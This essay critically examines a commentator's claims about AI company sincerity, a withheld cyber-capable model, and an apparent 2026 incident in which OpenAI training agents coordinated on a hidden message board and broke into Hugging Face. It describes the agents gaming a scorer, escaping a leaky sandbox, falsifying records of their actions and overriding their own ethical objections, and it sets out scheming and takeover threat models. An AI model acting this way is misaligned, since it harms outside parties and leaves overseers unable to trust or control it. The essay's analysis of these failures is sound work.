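A better rule would give more weight to people who give something up to speak. Hinton gave up his job at Google. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The journalist Taylor Lorenz still accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific instances of negligence (Fortune, 2026). She reasonably objected to his lack of evidence rather than his motives. His resignation is good evidence that he believed what he said, but not that he was right.

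### Judging belief by behavior

Romero also tests sincerity by comparing what people in the industry say with what they do. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, Romero (2025) answered "Then stop" in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*. He was writing about employment, but critics make the same reply to warnings of extinction. Newport thinks it would be monstrous for a company that believed its own warnings not to stop.

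The reply has moral force, but it's a weak test of whether an executive believes his own warnings. He may think AI could be catastrophic and also think that if his company stopped, a less careful one would take its place. This reasoning is convenient and may be wrong, but he can sincerely believe it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how such a company sounds either hypocritical or manipulative when it warns of disaster while spending hundreds of billions on speed. Axios adds that laboratory staff work with models the public hasn't seen. They may therefore have good reasons for alarm that their critics can't check.

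The July 2025 essay applies the test to forecasts of AGI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis put it one to five years away, and Romero noted that AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid progress, settled on 2027. He cited only the forecast's date and didn't discuss its scenario. Meanwhile, top researchers kept changing employers. He argued that people would leave a laboratory in the middle of the race to AGI only if all the laboratories were going to get there together, which he thought unlikely, or if none were. He concluded that no laboratory was close and that the short timelines were wishful thinking.

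Someone who expects the world to change in three years might change jobs for other reasons, such as getting the money sooner or working at a company with more computers. Romero's later writing also undercuts the conclusion. By April 2026 he was describing the newest systems as "near-AGI" and expected three to five companies to be able to build one within months, so the companies were reaching that point at roughly the same time.

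Romero gives a different reason for distrust in the same essay. He complains that companies design chatbots to flatter people and keep them hooked, and writes that this carelessness tells him all he needs to know about how responsible they will be "when the future of humanity is in their hands". If executives exaggerate, the risk may be smaller than they say, but if they are also reckless, the danger looks larger because they can't be trusted to manage whatever risk exists.

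In his December 2025 list, Romero advised readers to treat warnings from executives like Jack Clark as marketing, but two months earlier he had come close to rejecting that rule in *On the Psychology of AI People* (Romero, 2025). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had compared AI to a "real and mysterious creature" that people wished were a pile of clothes on a chair. Romero thought that people who make such statements could be right, sincere but wrong, or wrong and aware of it. He accepted that marketing plays some part but called it "deeply unserious" to treat it as the only or main explanation.

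The three readings also leave out the common case of someone who profits from saying something true, as drug companies do when they advertise medicines that work. Romero came to a similar view by September 2026, when he judged that people at OpenAI were both frightened and taking advantage of the fear.

### The model the public couldn't have

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners, who would use it to repair their systems. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, compared this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, an early ancestor of ChatGPT, which it released six months later. He still wasn't sure whether that had been a marketing gimmick, but he leaned toward thinking OpenAI was genuinely worried. In his view, OpenAI had been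 cautious because it didn't know what its model could do, whereas Anthropic was cautious because it knew what Mythos could do.

Here he used a better test than the one in his December list. He wrote that a company that leaves "a ton of money on the table" must have a good reason, and he compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon for code that nobody would want on open sale. The forgone revenue isn't conclusive evidence, since scarcity can also be good publicity, but it makes Anthropic's warning more credible than one that cost the company nothing.

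Eight days later, in *Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore*, Romero (2026) was angrier and announced that "the non-democratic era of AI" had begun. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with a chart showing Mythos beating it on all 11 tests they shared. Romero found it strange that the company told the public about a model it wouldn't let them use, and he wrote in a section heading that "AI" stands for "appeasing investors". In June, in *Kayfable*, he was still asking what Anthropic actually wanted.

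Unequal access is a fair complaint, because it gives a few companies and governments an advantage that nobody voted for, but it is not evidence that the danger was invented. If Mythos really resembled a nuclear weapon, a responsible owner would restrict it, and by Romero's own comparison leaving it unrestricted would have been worse. The era he announced also proved less closed than he feared. In its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

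Anthropic's claims about Mythos were also easier to check than a forecast of extinction. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The engineers who maintain a browser can test whether a reported flaw exists without trusting Anthropic.

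## What did he conclude from the 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

Romero concluded that the companies building AI are "no longer in control" of it. He wrote this in *The AI Industry Has a Really Dark Secret You Should Know About*, which he published within about a week of August 26, 2026, when outside investigators reported on the attack.

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. Within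 hours they found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they got it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Romero adds that agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May. He says OpenAI noticed an intrusion on July 4 only because the agents had accidentally caused an outage, and that it wiped their message board without knowing the board existed. The agents had a new board four days later.

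Romero calls the agents' behavior "myopic deception" because they carried out each step skillfully but misunderstood the overall purpose. He compares them to someone who picks the lock of Sam Altman's mansion, gets past the guard dog and the security door, and leaves with only the ball he came to fetch, whereas a human burglar would have given up sooner or stolen more.

### Why the agents cheated

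Romero's explanation starts with how OpenAI trains its models. It uses reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's work, as it can for coding and mathematics problems. The program checks the result, not how the model reached it. As one commentator Romero quotes puts it, "You move towards exactly the things you specify, not the things you want." This leads to score-seeking, in which a model pursues a high grade by any means, including cheating, instead of doing the task as intended. Score-seeking is a form of misalignment, the general term for an AI pursuing something other than what its developers or users wanted.

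Impossible tasks make this worse. Suppose a task can't be solved honestly, but a cheat works once in a hundred attempts. Honest attempts always score zero, so training can only strengthen the cheat. Penalizing detected cheats only partly helps, because undetected ones still earn full marks.

This is a good explanation, but nobody has confirmed it for this case. The METR investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, and a commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that people inferred the score-seeking motive from the agents' behavior and did not observe it directly. Score-seeking also doesn't explain why some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in order to get information for the others. Romero replies that they mostly did so when they already expected a zero because they had seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. That explains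 why they had little to lose by helping, but a pure score-seeker with no hope of a score has no reason to help anybody. Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help "peers", which is more worrying than score-seeking because agents that pool what they learn are harder to contain than agents that each pursue their own grade.

In a footnote, Romero quotes a former industry employee who said that companies had built nearly all their training exercises in a rush, and that they encouraged models to work around whatever was broken. He says this moved him a little toward the view that "humans are just dumb". If the account is accurate, part of the remedy is ordinary engineering, since companies can repair their exercises and stop rewarding workarounds.

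### Scruples in the wrong place

Some agents objected to what the others were doing, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to join. But according to Wijk and colleagues, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent quickly took part, even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was wrong and outside their task.

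Romero calls this "jagged morality", after "jagged intelligence", the uneven mix of brilliance and stupidity in AI models. In his main example, one agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as unethical "social engineering", which means manipulating people to get into a system, while their group of agents was breaking into a company.

Romero's example is weaker than he makes it sound. The message he quotes forbids emailing the owner through infrastructure the agents had already exploited, and the owner would have some reason to object to such an email. The agents also used vetoes to avoid interfering with each other, so the ethical wording may have masked a practical concern. He has a better example in a single message where an agent states a rule and decides to break it two sentences later. The agent noted that attacking an outside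 company was beyond the intended scope, then that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue."

To show where this could lead, Romero imagines an agent that has to reconcile a patient's medication records. The pharmacy's system lists 10 mg of methotrexate once a week, but the hospital's discharge summary lists 10 mg once a day, and the document that would show which is correct is missing. A person would stop and ask, but the agent discovers that a badly designed connection lets it edit the active prescription, so it changes "weekly" to "daily". The records now agree, the agent passes, and a nurse unaware of the change gives the patient seven times the intended dose, which can be fatal.

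The agent in this story can cause the patient's death without ill will or even a preference for the wrong dose. If a program checks only whether two records match, two that list a daily dose score as well as two that list a weekly one. But the patient dies only if several people have also failed. Someone gave the agent permission to edit prescriptions, someone chose agreement as the measure of success, and no pharmacist questioned a daily dose of a drug well known to be dangerous when taken daily. Hospitals can fix all three failures without working out how to give a machine good values.

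Romero draws a much larger conclusion, that for a sufficiently persistent agent nothing lies beyond the task: "Not one life. Not all." He grants that companies train models to care about human life and says he doesn't know how much the models care. But a few lines later he calls it inevitable that an agent weighing a life against its task will eventually decide the life isn't worth enough. In 2023 he had criticized other people for going from ignorance to confidence in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* presents a similar case, but as a question: if the researcher about to discover the cheating were riding in a driverless taxi, would the AI hack the taxi and kill the researcher? The evidence doesn't justify more than a question, because the METR investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

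He also cites the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death *The New York Times* reported in 2025. According to the newspaper, Raine had confided in ChatGPT, which discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning. Romero thinks both cases show an AI serving the immediate request without understanding the stakes. That may be true, but the kind of training he blames for the hack cannot by itself explain what the chatbot wrote, because a conversation has no answer that a program can check.

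### Does it matter whether the agents think?

Romero is impatient with people who respond that the agents only predict text. He replies sarcastically that he too would just be predicting his next step if he overthrew the Spanish government for a tasty enough reward. In his view, an AI that breaks into a company to pass a test is misaligned whether or not it has a mind. He writes that it makes no difference whether a tsunami is Poseidon's wrath, because "it destroys your home all the same". This argument improves on his old complaint about the stochastic parrot because it no longer depends on whether models understand anything.

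Skeptics reply that the cause of a tsunami matters to anyone trying to prevent the next disaster. People who blame Poseidon rather than an earthquake will make sacrifices to him instead of building sea walls and warning systems. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made roughly this objection to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose popular account of the incident described the rise and fall of agent "civilizations". A reader pasted Seth's post under Romero's essay. Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", but he thought that describing them in human terms distracts people from the poor isolation and testing that let the attack happen, risks misunderstanding why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

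Others share that view. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers the attack more a systems problem than an alignment problem and would rather read about it in the dry style of an air-crash report. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, finds the explanation for the frightening "swarms" relatively mundane. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, says OpenAI encouraged the human-like framing by reporting the events as though the main actors were models that had "gone rogue".

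Romero agrees with more of this than his sarcasm suggests. He admits in a footnote that he is conflicted about how to interpret the agents' messages. He thinks it is a mistake to take their "sacrifice" and "altruism" for granted, because that lets people who want to treat AI systems as persons bring in their assumptions unexamined. He still uses the usual vocabulary and adds his own term, "hive society". He could have told the same story with less of that vocabulary. The agents habitually divided up work and passed on discoveries, and this behavior made the attack more effective whether or not they experienced anything.

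Romero concluded that the attack was "much less a human issue than an AI issue", but his own account lists human failures. OpenAI had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, left monitoring of its reasoning turned off, given it broken tasks and put it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with holes in it. The attack needed both the holes and an agent that went looking for them, so nobody can say which contributed more. The two causes need different remedies, because better isolation would have prevented this attack but left OpenAI with a model still inclined to search for holes.

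### "It will happen again"

Romero's "dark secret" is that the companies have lost control. That is a fair description of those weeks at OpenAI. The agents communicated for two months before the company understood what was happening, and they kept compromising OpenAI's systems after Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. But OpenAI said it could have avoided the incident by running its monitoring of the agents' reasoning. Leaving the monitoring off was negligent, but it doesn't show that the monitoring wouldn't work. Romero also asks how long knowing about an attack will be enough to stop it. That is a good question about future systems, but the incident doesn't answer it.

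Romero is certain that such attacks will recur however careful the companies become. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had argued that the same abilities that made the attack possible can help defenders find and repair weaknesses first. Romero answers that defense "is bounded by anticipation" and attack "by possibility", so an attacker needs only one method that the defenders didn't think of. He gives the example of a medieval fortress builder, who would thicken the walls but never prepare for an air raid, because nobody had imagined aircraft. He adds that a superintelligence would by definition think of things we can't.

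Arithmetic supports part of Romero's conclusion. Hugging Face recovered records of 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. If each action had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success would be about 83 percent. Agents can easily keep trying, so a defense that has to work every time will eventually fail.

This shows that perfect security is impossible, but not that a failure must be catastrophic. For a catastrophe, an intruder also has to go unnoticed for long enough and reach something that nobody can repair. Even if a break-in is certain, a one-in-ten chance of staying hidden and a one-in-a-hundred chance of then reaching something irreparable would make the chance of catastrophe one in a thousand. Defenders can make both steps less likely without foreseeing the attacker's method, just as a fire door holds back a fire whatever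 its cause. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the affected credentials, imposed stricter controls on its computing clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. All of these measures would help against a new kind of attack.

But the incident is poor evidence for such optimism. According to Romero, the agents read only five datasets, all related to the scorer, although they might have been able to reach the company's main database. Wijk and colleagues report that a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, around the start of July 12, but don't know why. The damage was small partly because the agents' goal was so narrow and partly because of luck. A more capable agent would also be better at breaking in, hiding and doing harm, so all the figures in the example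 would rise together.

Romero's argument is more convincing outside computing. He concedes that in cybersecurity, fixing a weakness is said to be easier than exploiting it, but he points out that making a deadly airborne virus, though hard, is much easier than stopping the pandemic it could cause. A virus can't be recalled after its release in the way that Hugging Face revoked its passwords.

His next step is less well supported. He calls it "a small leap" from superhuman hacking to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he fears that they will do it without human supervision. Breaking into computers and inventing better training methods are different skills, and he gives no argument that one leads quickly to the other. But the trend is real. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company described in early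 September how it was already using AI to speed up its research.

### Myopic or scheming

How dangerous such agents could become depends on their goals. In a post that Romero discusses at length, Redwood Research distinguishes a score-seeker from a "schemer", an AI with long-term goals of its own that it hides during training so it can act on them later. A schemer would try to survive, copy itself or sabotage the research meant to correct it. As far as anyone knows, these agents tried none of that. They did learn to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the agents METR's investigators examined did so in small tests. But their written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

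Romero accepts the distinction but ignores it in his opening pages. He begins with a comic story in which an Alexa speaker plots with the air conditioner, the fridge and the washing machine to injure its owner overnight, whereas the agents he goes on to describe were not trying to hurt anyone.

A score-seeker is less dangerous because it doesn't care about being caught once the grade is in, so people are likely to see it misbehave and get a chance to respond. Redwood still warns that more powerful models with the same fault would plausibly find civilization's defenses weak and break through them with the same "lack of hesitation". Cotra went further, writing that the attack seemed to her more than halfway to a "full-blown" AI takeover. Her starting point was the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. She thinks another jump of that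 size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and take over from there.

Her remark conveys how close a takeover seemed to her, not how probable it is. The remaining steps could also be harder than the earlier ones, since they include staying hidden from people who are now looking. The reader who commented on Redwood's post called the path from score-seeking to takeover a coherent threat model, but said the incident didn't establish it. Romero quotes Redwood and Cotra with evident alarm but doesn't test either claim. He asks what a society of millions of such agents might produce over years, and says this question is why so many people are worried.

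### Keeping his distance

Even so, Romero doesn't join the existential-risk advocates. He writes that he would see no reason to panic if the problem were confined to OpenAI, because "we could just bomb their data centers as our modern Nostradamus once argued". He evidently means Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should agree to ban large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The joke leaves out the treaty, which was the main part of the proposal, and turns enforcing an international ban into attacking an American company. It also undercuts Romero's own position. He goes on to say that the problem has spread to Anthropic's models and that one company's caution can't contain it. Yudkowsky wanted a ban to cover everyone for the same reason.

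Romero is no more hopeful about diplomacy. He responds to the July letter from laboratory employees with "Nice try" and cites a Reuters report that the US government was preparing to make other countries choose between its AI coalition and China's. In August, much of the American industry supported a second letter, about cyber defense, and he notes that no major Chinese AI company did. He writes that humans are stuck in "Bronze Age" arms races while AI agents learn to cooperate on the scale of a civilization.

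He also accuses the METR investigators of a strong bias. He says they had largely accepted from the start that AI is humanlike, so they asked what the agents did and why instead of how OpenAI had failed. He is right about what the report leaves out. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of them about the company's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't public. But these omissions are weak evidence of what the investigators wanted to know, since The Decoder reports that METR had itself called for investigations into which safeguards were active and what in training had caused the misbehavior. Romero quotes the investigators' admission that the need for good relations with AI companies had influenced their judgment in drafting the report, but he omits a later sentence in the same footnote, where Wijk and colleagues say they still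 stand by their conclusions.

Romero considers and rejects the theory that OpenAI staged the attack to make the government act. He thinks OpenAI's people are "genuinely scared" but also taking advantage of their fear, and he leaves open whether they are right to be scared. He compares the company to an antivirus firm selling the cure for a virus it is said to have released. There is some evidence that they are scared. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon as seeming "spooked". Kahn reports that in September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of new dangers from accelerating progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, on the same weekend that OpenAI explained how AI was speeding up its work.

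Romero's double explanation fits that weekend well, but it would fit almost anything OpenAI said, since an alarming statement can count as fear and a reassuring one as marketing. OpenAI's actions are more informative. Romero mentions that the company delayed Astra and put its largest planned training run on hold, and it could have given up less if it only wanted to look frightened.
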